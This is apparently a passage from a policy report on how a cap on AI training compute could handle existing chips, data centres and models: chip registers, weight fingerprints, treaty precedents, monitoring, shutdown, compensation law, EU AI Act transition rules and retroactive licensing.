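| 1,000 | 0.005% | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | under 3 hours | 8 weeks |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 25 minutes | 9 days |

If the world's stock grew to 60 million chips and the number of hidden chips stayed the same, every figure in the second column would fall by two-thirds, but the times would not change. Registering every new chip would therefore make the register look more complete but would not make the hidden chips any less dangerous.

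The bottom row is an upper bound, since smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers and nobody could easily connect them all. The second row is more worrying for MIRI's draft. A thousand hidden chips could break the cap of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size. At the price they give for H100s, it would cost about $31 million, which governments and many companies could afford. A higher cap is easier to protect. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same thousand chips would need more than 30 years to reach the cap, so inspectors could concentrate on clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

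Governments themselves may also hide chips. Barnett notes that states might refuse to include military data centres, or might stockpile chips before a ban. Even a state that has declared everything must convince its rivals that it has, and it can hardly do that without letting them into sensitive sites.

### What a declaration of weights can prove

Article V covers only chips. A similar register for models could record each model's training compute, its known copies and a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights.

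A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, such as the one holding a model's weights. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one number in it gives a completely different string. Nobody can recover the weights from the string. A developer could therefore file the fingerprint on the cut-off date, keep the model secret, and show years later that the model on its servers is the one it declared. This would settle most disputes about whether a model is old enough for an exemption, because nobody can train a model after the cut-off that matches a fingerprint filed before it.

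A regulator cannot tell from the fingerprint what the file contains. A half-trained model or a file of random numbers has a valid fingerprint, so inspectors would have to load the file and test it. The method also fails to identify altered copies. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed version has a different fingerprint even though it behaves much like the original.

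The other two entries, training compute and the list of copies, depend more on trust. For training compute, a regulator would have only the developer's logs and invoices. The list of copies can be accurate for a model that runs only on the developer's servers and those of one or two cloud companies. For an open-weight model, the list could include the sites that offer the download, but not the people who have downloaded the weights from them.

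All of this helps to prove that a declared model exists, but it can't rule out undeclared ones. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A data centre can be traced through its power use, heat and chip purchases, but a stored copy of a model leaves no such traces. Running the copy may not expose it either. Barnett notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a cluster of only a few, which could fall below the threshold for the chip register. Because stored copies are so hard to detect, a developer that has deleted a model may be unable to convince anyone that no copy is left.

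### How first declarations fared elsewhere

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material in May 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single experiment in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the dust. Plutonium decays at a known rate, so they could date the separations, and the results pointed to several separations over about three years. The waste also did not match the plutonium it had supposedly come from. American satellite photographs then showed two sites that looked like undeclared waste stores. The IAEA asked to inspect them, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but had not established how much plutonium was missing.

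South Africa submitted its nuclear inventory in 1991, after secretly building six nuclear bombs and taking them apart. The IAEA compared the declared uranium with years of operating records from the enrichment plant and at first found apparent discrepancies. In 1993 the government admitted to the former weapons programme, opened its sites and let inspectors interview staff. With a cooperative government and a single small programme to check, the agency took about two years to conclude that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have produced.

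**Chemical weapons.** The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives a new member 30 days to declare its stocks and factories. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities, most of which inspectors have seen destroyed. Some declarations left weapons out:

- Albania reported about 16 tonnes of chemical agent only in 2003, years after joining, when officials came across it in old military bunkers.
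- Libya declared a stockpile in 2004 but kept back shells filled with mustard agent. The government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi's disclosed them in 2011.
- Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013. Inspectors found traces of agents that were not on the list, and Syria amended its declaration repeatedly without resolving the doubts. They got access to undeclared sites only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

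**Missiles.** The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union worked better. The two sides exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their strategic weapons, updated them every six months, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. Each had been photographing the other's silos and submarine bases for decades, so a large omission would have risked detection. The Soviet data of 1987 for an earlier treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, did not include SS-23 missiles that Moscow had supplied to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. These became public only in 1990, as the communist governments there were collapsing.

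Large chip clusters are most like the missiles in silos, because satellites can see them and rivals already have their own lists. Small clusters are closer to Libya's shells. Chips leave no radioactive dust, so inspectors would depend on sales records and informants, and in Libya and Syria the full facts began to emerge only after a change of government. Scher and colleagues therefore propose protection and incentives for whistleblowers. The SS-23 case also has a direct parallel, because each party registers only the clusters in its own territory. A company could move chips to a country outside the agreement before the register opened, and no government would have to declare them.

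### What owners gain or lose by declaring

Owners' incentive to declare honestly depends on what happens to declared assets. If declared assets are exempted, owners have a reason to overstate what they have. A developer could declare a model finished while it is still in training, or file fingerprints for dozens of intermediate versions and decide later which to keep. A company could list a half-built data centre. Owners have a reason to conceal assets that would be destroyed if declared. The owner of a thousand H100s would keep $31 million worth of hardware by not declaring it. Under MIRI's draft, declared clusters stay in use under monitoring, so owners lose less by declaring them, but a government that wanted a secret project would still leave some undeclared.

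An authority can detect overstatement by checking that each item on a company's list was working on the cut-off date. To detect concealment, it can use factory output, power use and informants to look for items missing from the list. It may need both checks for the same company, which could overstate its models and conceal some of its chips.

Drafters can reduce the incentive to hide existing clusters by treating anything not registered by the deadline as new. An owner who hid an old cluster would then permanently lose its exemption and risk penalties for running it without a licence. This works only if the exemption is valuable, so it gives no reason to declare to an owner whose declared chips would be scrapped. It also gives everyone else another reason to register half-built data centres.

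## Existing data centres: monitored use, retrofit, shutdown or destruction

Once a government knows where the chips are, it has to decide what their owners may do with them. The mildest option is to let a data centre keep running under monitoring, and the harshest is to destroy the chips. In between, the government can require new controls on the chips, move them to another site or have them switched off.

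Chips already installed are harder to govern than future ones because they weren't designed to report to a regulator. Nvidia's H100 has circuits that count its operations, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that they are meant for debugging and that anyone who controls the firmware, the chip's built-in software, can access them. A regulator could issue new firmware, but owners could decline to install it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips whose activity outsiders can't verify will stay in service through a long transition period, leaving a significant share of the world's computing power outside any hardware-based regime.

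### Continued use under monitoring

Under MIRI's draft, the owners of large data centres that stay in place would have to accept continuous on-site verification. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were computing, and inspectors could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. Scher and colleagues compare this to American nuclear power plants, each of which has two resident government inspectors.

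The owner keeps the chips and the income from them, so the main drawback is the loss of secrecy. Cloud companies hold their customers' data, and armed forces may not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. The draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties may find this unfair.

Monitoring fails if an operator can disguise a training run as permitted work. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but the data centres' operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to fool it, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use alone. Barnett adds that suspicion of cheating alone could undermine an agreement between rivals.

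### Retrofitted controls

A retrofit adds controls to the chip or its server, so that compliance depends less on people watching the site. Aguirre is optimistic about this approach. His *How to not build AGI*, in Keep the Future Human, proposes metered licences, similar to the offline licensing in the Compute Pause Button, and claims that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues think a state could probably defeat the security of current chips. Both may be right, because a licence check might well work on a cloud company that doesn't want to break it but fail against a government that does and has the chips, the building and plenty of time.

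*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a sturdier retrofit, in which technicians replace a server's network card or management controller with a processor that enforces the rules. This is quicker than designing a new chip and needs less help from the chip's designer. But an attacker can separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one, so the server may also need a tamper-resistant enclosure. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much such a processor would slow the chip.

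The usual source for development times is *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security. Two later papers cite it with different figures:

| | Scher and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Development, according to Aarne and colleagues | 2 to 5 years, or months for less secure versions | 18 months to 4 years |
| Getting new, secure chips into wide use, according to Aarne and colleagues | about 4 more years | 4 more years |
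| Retrofitting old chips instead | 1 to 2 years if governments already track them (MIRI's own estimate) | no estimate |

The development times probably differ because Aarne and colleagues gave separate estimates for different kinds of attacker. Scher and colleagues chose the figures for a competent state that cheats in secret and would face serious consequences if caught. Writing in November 2025, they thought the full two to five years still lay ahead. Adding one to two years for the retrofit gives a date between late 2028 and late 2032. AI chips typically last only a few years, so by then owners will have retired many of the chips in use today.

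Engineers have built little monitoring or enforcement hardware since. In April 2026 Ansari listed on-chip metering, which would keep a tamper-resistant count of a chip's operations, among the mechanisms that still lack a working prototype. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described hardware enforcement as mostly policy proposals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives a fairly detailed design in which thousands of small circuits each check for a licence, but the circuits have to be part of the chip from the start. Nvidia announced monitoring software in December 2025 that can report a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it.

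### Relocation into declared sites

Small clusters are too numerous to inspect one by one, so MIRI's draft would require chips in clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents to be moved to larger sites. A large data centre would have to move its chips only if nobody could secure the building.

The receiving sites need spare power, cooling and floor space, and building these may take longer than finding the small clusters. The draft's deadlines are inconsistent. Article V sets a 120-day deadline for every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but an appendix timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

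Some governments may object, for military reasons, to moving their chips to a few large sites. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that such sites are easier to disable if a party breaks the agreement, but the chips' owner may see this as a reason to keep them dispersed.

### Powering off under inspection

Article VII requires the owner to switch off a cluster whose use inspectors can't verify. The inspectors then only have to confirm that the chips have no power, which is far easier than interpreting their activity. Barnett calls this a last resort, because the owner loses all income from running existing models. The chips also lose value while they stand idle. Scher and colleagues give a price of about $31,000 per H100 in 2025, so a cluster of 100,000 chips costs about $3.1 billion. If the chips last five years, each year of shutdown wastes more than $600 million of that.

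Many sites could be shut down in the early years. Scher and colleagues expect that, until remote monitoring is secure, chips will have to be either inspected continuously on site or shut down. A country without enough trained inspectors might therefore have to switch off clusters whose owners had done nothing wrong.

A shutdown is easy to reverse. A government that expels the inspectors still has the building, the network and the chips, and can turn the power back on.

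### Supervised destruction

Destruction is the only option that permanently removes a chip. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would supervise destruction, and selling salvaged parts would require special permission. The draft suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored cluster, but it doesn't order the destruction of working chips.

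Destroying every AI chip would be very expensive. The stock at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, would have cost about $600 billion at MIRI's price of roughly $30,000 each. Owners would also have to stop running existing models, including those in everyday use.

Destroying chips achieves little if factories keep making them. At the 2025 rate, manufacturers produce 100,000 H100-equivalents every three days. A country with access to that supply could replace a destroyed cluster almost at once, so a regime that destroys chips also has to control or close the factories.

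### How quickly a spared cluster could break the cap

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the agreement needs to train a prohibited model. At MIRI's figure of 10^15 useful operations per second for each H100, a cluster of 100,000 performs 10^20 per second, and the time for a training run is the total FLOP divided by that speed:

- 10^24 FLOP takes 10^4 seconds, or a little under three hours.
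- 10^26 FLOP takes 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days.
- 10^27 FLOP takes 10^7 seconds, or just under four months.

If training were less efficient and each chip performed only 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the first run would take seven hours and the second would take 29 days.

The strength of a cap that leaves such clusters standing therefore depends on the monitoring and the response to a violation. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP could finish in that time, so only inspectors already on site or an automatic cut-off could stop it.

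However, a party could break the cap without building a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP partly because they expected models trained with that much compute and 2025 algorithms to be safe. They are mainly concerned about a model well beyond today's best, and nobody knows how much compute that would take. If it took 10^27 FLOP, other governments would have almost four months to react if the party used a cluster of 100,000 chips, but only about eight days if it used a site with 1.5 million, like the largest on Epoch AI's list. The party would also need data, tested code and experienced staff. The countries with the largest clusters are the most likely to have all of these.

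Scher and colleagues address the objection that their plan leaves too little time to stop a country that decides to break out. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, compared with the twelve days in the calculation above. They reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough, and that a longer breakout time isn't clearly worth the loss of every service that runs on AI chips.

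This reply is more convincing for secret violations than for open ones. Good monitoring would reveal a forbidden run within hours, but someone would still have to stop it, and the violator might be the United States or China. MIRI's draft would also make an open violation faster in one respect, because it would gather scattered chips into large sites. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would need almost eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP, so limiting the size of each site would slow a violation without destroying anything. But it would also multiply the number of sites to inspect, and it would work only if a government couldn't quickly link them.

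### Compensation

Whether a government has to pay the owners depends on the option it chooses and its country's law. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could centralise chips by taking them and compensating their owners. They also mention milder measures, such as cheap electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored sites.

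Under American law, the government must pay owners when it takes possession of their property, but it often owes nothing when it only restricts what they may do with it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the first rule to personal property, in that case raisins, so it would presumably cover AI chips. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer got no compensation after a state ban on alcohol wiped out most of his brewery's value. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers, even those acquired before the law existed, partly because owners could still keep them. For cases in between, courts weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action.

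A ban on large training runs looks like regulation rather than a taking, especially if owners can still earn money by using the chips for inference. Monitoring probably isn't a taking either. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court treated a rule that let union organisers onto farms as a taking, but said that health and safety inspections generally are not. A long shutdown is harder to classify, because the owner keeps the chips but can't use them at all. Forced relocation and destruction would give owners the strongest claims to compensation, though a government could argue that it was removing a danger to the public.

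Foreign owners can also seek compensation under investment treaties. Many of these treaties require states to compensate investors for expropriation, including measures that have the same effect without a formal seizure, and let investors bring claims before international arbitrators. The Swedish company Vattenfall brought such a claim after Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power plants. Germany ended the dispute in 2021 by agreeing to pay Vattenfall and three other operators about €2.4 billion. But in 2016 Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay over the country's tobacco-packaging rules, because the arbitrators accepted them as legitimate health regulation.

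American companies own many data centres abroad, so host governments could face claims of this kind. The United States and China have no investment treaty with each other. Other parties to an AI agreement could reduce the risk of claims by agreeing that measures the agreement requires don't count as expropriation.

### Half-built sites and ordered chips

A data centre under construction has no chips to register, but its owner may already have spent billions. MIRI's draft would let the owner finish building, because chip sales within and between member countries would be presumed approved as long as inspectors track the chips to a declared site. The agreement's governing council could limit annual chip production to stop capacity from growing too fast. A regime that exempts only existing clusters would instead have to decide whether a site counts as existing once it has a permit, a foundation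 or a working computer.

American towns are already arguing about data centres, although they are more concerned about electricity, water and noise than AI training. Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November 2026 and chose restriction in 40. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, sorts the year's measures into bans and pauses on permits, advisory votes, approval rules, and referendums on particular projects. These mostly concern what developers may build, so data centres already in operation are largely safe. Approved projects are less safe, because some referendums were about a rezoning or a financing deal for a named site.

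The clearest dispute is in Trenton, Ohio, where about 80 percent of voters approved a ban on building data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts while the developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt one. Prologis sued the city on 12 November, arguing that the ban can't apply to a project that is "vested, permitted and substantially constructed". Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer who has a valid permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it can often finish the project despite a later change in the law. Lawyers for local taxpayers dispute that the project is protected, according to Nissley (2026), in *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*. Some residents have since asked to join the case because they suspect the city and Prologis want the same outcome, as Nissley (2026) reports in *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data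 center ban after developer's challenge*. Construction was continuing in mid-November, according to Knobel (2026), in *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*.

Other disputes have gone both ways:

- In Chatham County, North Carolina, a state judge exempted a developer from a one-year moratorium. The developer had spent $11 million on plans for a 750-megawatt site, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.
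- A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a moratorium, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property right it was claiming, as Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports. The developer may sue again.
- Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, citing an exemption issue that affected a $550 million project in the town of Jay, according to McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm.

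An international regime that spared every approved site would allow a great deal of computing power. The Trenton site alone could run about 180,000 H100s, assuming 700 watts for each chip and another 700 for the rest of the server and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that developers expect to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. If all of it went to AI, that would be enough for 27 million H100s on the same assumption, more than the world's stock at the end of 2025.

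Ordered chips are easier to deal with than half-built sites, because the manufacturer can sell them to someone else or not make them. The buyer may have no claim against the American government for the lost order, even if it is left with an expensive empty building. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company lost a profitable steel contract because the government had requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the company nothing.

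Drafters also have to decide when an exempt site has become a new one. Hollis, Maine, will vote on 8 December on a 180-day pause for "new or expanded" data centres, with a threshold of 2,500 square feet (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). A floor-area test suits a town, but an AI company can multiply its computing power by putting newer chips in the same building. An AI regime would therefore need to exempt the particular chips on the register and treat any replacements as new.

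## Exempting existing models or licensing them after the fact

An exemption for existing chips expires on its own, because owners replace AI chips every few years. A model's weights don't wear out, so an exemption for an existing model lasts until the law ends it or people stop using the model. Drafters have to decide whether to exempt old models permanently or require their holders to comply with the new rules later.

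### Whether old investments deserve an exemption

The economic argument against exemptions comes from *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986). Every change in government policy creates gains or losses for people who made long-term investments under the old rules. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, argued that uncertainty about government policy is in many respects like any other business risk. Governments don't usually compensate a company when its customers move to a rival, and on this view they need not protect it from a new law either. The argument depends on investors being able to foresee a possible change in the law and to spread or insure the risk. Under those conditions, an exemption relieves them of a risk they should have considered and encourages them to invest too much in things that a government is likely to restrict.

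OpenAI was calling for licences in 2023, so anyone who trained a large model after that knew a government might require one. The details of regulation were harder to predict. President Biden's reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, and the EU has postponed parts of its AI Act. Critics also point out that the argument assumes laws tend to improve. If a new law is a mistake, shielding old investments from it limits the damage.

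Shavell (2008) made the main argument for exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. He argues that adapting to a new rule costs money, and that people who obeyed the old rule have already prevented some of the harm, so the new rule's benefit is only the additional harm it prevents.

Suppose a rule would cut a model's expected harm from $50 million to $10 million. If a developer can meet the rule for $20 million while designing a new model, the rule is worth having. If changing a finished model costs $60 million, applying the rule to that model costs more than the harm it prevents. And if the developer had already cut the expected harm to $25 million under an earlier rule, the new one would prevent only another $15 million, so even a $20 million adjustment would not be worth making.

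The decision to exempt an existing model should depend on the cost of meeting the new rule and the harm the model could still do. A large training bill is not in itself a reason for an exemption, because the developer has already spent that money whether or not the model needs a licence.

Shavell's second premise is weak for most AI models. Most frontier models came out before any law required safety measures, so there is little past compliance to count beyond what developers did voluntarily. By contrast, a factory that predates a new pollution law may already have filters installed under an earlier one. Whether the first premise holds depends on the rule. Testing a finished model or guarding its weights better costs little compared with training it, while removing something from its training data may require retraining it from scratch. Shavell's argument therefore supports requiring tests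 of old models but exempting them from rules about how developers should have trained them.

The harm a model can still do also depends on how long it stays in use. Companies usually replace their commercial models within a year or two, so an expensive change to a model near retirement achieves little. However, an open-weight model can stay in use for as long as anyone wants to use it.

Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, also questions whether investors can insure against changes in the law. Insurers rarely offer this cover because a legal change can cause losses to many policyholders at once, as a licensing regime would to every frontier developer. Shavell concludes that new standards should be somewhat milder than would otherwise be efficient. This argument supports a gentle transition but not a permanent exemption. It is weaker for the shareholders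 of Google or Meta, who can spread their risks, than for a start-up with one model.

Requiring a licence for future use of an existing model isn't retroactive in the strict sense, because it doesn't punish anyone for past training. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a law isn't retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on earlier law.

### Article 111 of the EU's AI Act

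Article 111 of the EU's AI Act contains the most detailed rules so far on existing AI. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed several of the Act's deadlines. The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, from high-risk systems, which are either applications for sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, or parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The table uses the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces.

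| What is already on the market or in use | Cut-off date | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Compliance by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for sensitive purposes | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
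| Parts of certain large EU databases, such as those for border control | 2 August 2027 | Compliance by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Marking of their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

The Act's outright bans, for example on detecting employees' emotions at work, apply to every system regardless of its age.

Article 111 gives existing general-purpose models a later deadline but does not exempt them (CMS, *EU's AI Act published in Official Journal, transition periods now known*). By August 2027, the provider of an existing model must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider normally also has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. This is retroactive regulation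 but not licensing, because the provider doesn't need permission to keep offering the model.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a model nearly ready on 2 August 2025 did not get the two extra years to comply. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines (European Commission, 2025) told companies training or planning a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission within two weeks of that date. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a model from July 2025 can therefore keep selling it without documentation until August 2027, a year after its competitors began to risk fines for selling newer undocumented models.

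According to the guidelines, the later deadline covers an old model throughout its "entire lifecycle", so its provider can presumably keep improving it without losing the extra time. If another company changes the model heavily, DLA Piper explains, that company becomes the provider of a new model and has to comply at once. The Commission's usual test for a heavy change is whether it uses a third of the original training compute.

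The guidelines also give old models some permanent relief. Their providers don't have to retrain a model, or make it unlearn data, if:

- they can't do so for things that happened in the past;
- some of the information about the training data is missing; or
- retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

The provider must disclose and justify any such gap in its copyright policy and its summary of the training data. The guidelines aren't binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, and the EU's Court of Justice could take a stricter view. Still, their division of duties is close to the one Shavell's argument supports. The provider doesn't have to reconstruct its past training, but the guidelines don't excuse it from testing a powerful model, for which it needs only the weights.

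### High-risk systems and the disputed gap

A private company's high-risk system can stay exempt indefinitely. The reasons given in recital 177 of the Act (reproduced by SpringLex) are legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. The exemption also covers copies that the provider sells after the cut-off date. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider that lawfully marketed one unit before then may keep selling the same type and model without certification as long as the design stays the same. The number of exempt systems in use can therefore grow for years.

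During the Omnibus negotiations, lawyers and politicians disagreed about systems marketed between the old and new compliance dates. The original Article 111 exempted high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus would delay the duties for most high-risk systems until December 2027, but it wasn't clear whether the exemption's cut-off would move too. If it didn't, a system launched on 3 August 2026 would miss the exemption, and its provider would have to comply as soon as the duties began. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Grandfathering Gap* (2026) reported in May that legal analysts had raised this possibility and that the Commission had not confirmed it.

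Other critics feared that the cut-off would move. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that a hiring system marketed before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and expected companies to rush out their riskiest systems first.

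Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording of the exemption together. The exemption used to cover systems marketed before a fixed date, and now covers those marketed before "the date of application of Chapter III". The new cut-off is 16 months later for systems with sensitive purposes and two years later for those in regulated products.

The cut-off date is still somewhat uncertain because the sections of Chapter III apply from different dates, and one has applied since August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems are in the first three sections, so the natural reading is that the later dates set the cut-off. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement* also uses 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes. But the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gives the old cut-off of 2 August 2026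 next to the new timetable for the duties. A company that launches a hiring system this month is probably exempt, but it would be relying on the text of the law over the Commission's summary.

### Earlier models under American law

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, exempts earlier models from one of its main duties. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A model released in 2025 therefore needs no report unless its developer changes it substantially. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that applies to their frontier models, with no exception for old ones, although the framework is a general document and may contain little about any particular model.

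New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state amended it in March to bring it closer to California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It applies above 10^26 FLOP and, like California's law, requires a report for a new or substantially modified model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Its exemption for 2026 models matters little, since their developers already had to publish reports in California. Developers also have some say over when the exemption ends, because their frameworks must cover how they determine that a model has changed enough to need a new report (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

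The federal government also has a framework for frontier models. The Trump administration reportedly completed it in August 2026 but declined to publish it, so outsiders cannot check how it treats earlier models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, although the executive order behind it disclaims any mandatory licensing.

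The administration's earlier actions suggest that existing models aren't protected from new restrictions. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls, without any transition period, to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models that people were already using. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, writes that this removed the public's access. CSIS describes a narrower order that blocked access for people who aren't US citizens. Both may be right if Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its users' nationality and so had to block everyone.

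### Drugs, medical devices and chemicals

American regulators have faced the same problem with other products, on a larger scale. From 1938, drug manufacturers had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required proof that drugs work and, after a two-year grace period, applied this to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938. Reviewing those older drugs took about twenty years. The FDA lacked the staff to do it alone, so in 1966 it turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 expert panels. Progress was so slow that public-health groups sued, and in 1972 a federal court put the FDA on a timetable. By 1984 the agency had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending.

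Medical devices kept their exemption for much longer. Under a 1976 law, existing devices could stay on the market, and a manufacturer could sell a new one, usually without clinical trials, if it was "substantially equivalent" to a device from before the law. For the riskiest devices, Congress meant this to last only until the FDA called for full applications. But the FDA still cleared 228 high-risk devices this way between 2003 and 2007, according to the Government Accountability Office.

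An all-metal artificial hip from DePuy, for example, reached the American market by this route. The company recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. The FDA required full applications for all-metal hips in 2016, forty years after the law. The equivalence route is still open for moderate-risk devices, and most manufacturers of those devices use it.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 62,000 existing chemicals in use without a safety review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a court struck down most of the EPA's ban on asbestos because the agency had not met this standard. Over four decades the EPA restricted only a handful of existing chemicals. Congress changed the law in 2016 and ordered the EPA to evaluate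 existing chemicals, at least 20 at a time. The first resulting ban, on chrysotile asbestos, came in 2024. About 42,000 chemicals are in active use. Evaluating them all at a rate of 20 every three years would take more than 6,000 years, though most will never need a full evaluation.

The three laws differed most in who had to produce the evidence. A drug manufacturer without adequate studies lost its approval. Under the chemicals law, the EPA had to prove a risk, so a lack of studies protected the product. The device law was flawed in another way, because it let new products inherit the exemption. The EU's rule for high-risk systems is stricter, since a system keeps its exemption only if its design stays the same.

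An AI regulator would have far fewer products to review than any of these agencies. Epoch AI knew of only a few dozen models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, so a case-by-case review is feasible at that threshold, even with the models released since.

### A sequence for a retroactive licence

None of the proposals compared earlier spells out how to license a model that people already use. Drafters could start with a provisional permit for every model registered by its holder before the deadline. Registration would require only a fingerprint of the weights, a figure for training compute and the name of a responsible company, so the authority wouldn't have to test anything before the regime starts. The permit could impose some duties immediately, such as protecting the weights, reporting serious incidents and giving evaluators access. If the developer of an open-weight model doesn't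 apply, a company that hosts the model could.

The authority would then evaluate the models, starting with the most capable, but evaluation capacity would run short. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field of external evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. Two evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, which would give a developer that lost its licence good grounds for an appeal. American law has done little to create demand for such evaluators. CSIS reports that Illinois is the only state whose new law requires outside evaluation, while California and New York make it optional. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models before release, but only with five American developers. Many of the largest models are Chinese, so an international regime would also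 need evaluators whom both the American and Chinese governments trust.

The release of GPT-5.6 gives a rough idea of how long reviews might take. OpenAI began a limited preview at the government's request on 26 June 2026, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. If an authority spent the same twelve days on each model and reviewed them one at a time, it would need 13 months for the 33 models on Epoch AI's 2025 list and another nine for the 22 possible additions. The 324 known models above 10^23 FLOP would take more than ten years. Several teams could work in parallel, and some of the twelve days may have been waiting time. But the same people would also have to test new models, whose number is forecast to grow quickly. If the authority gave priority to new models because their developers were waiting to sell them, the old ones could easily remain on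 provisional permits for years.

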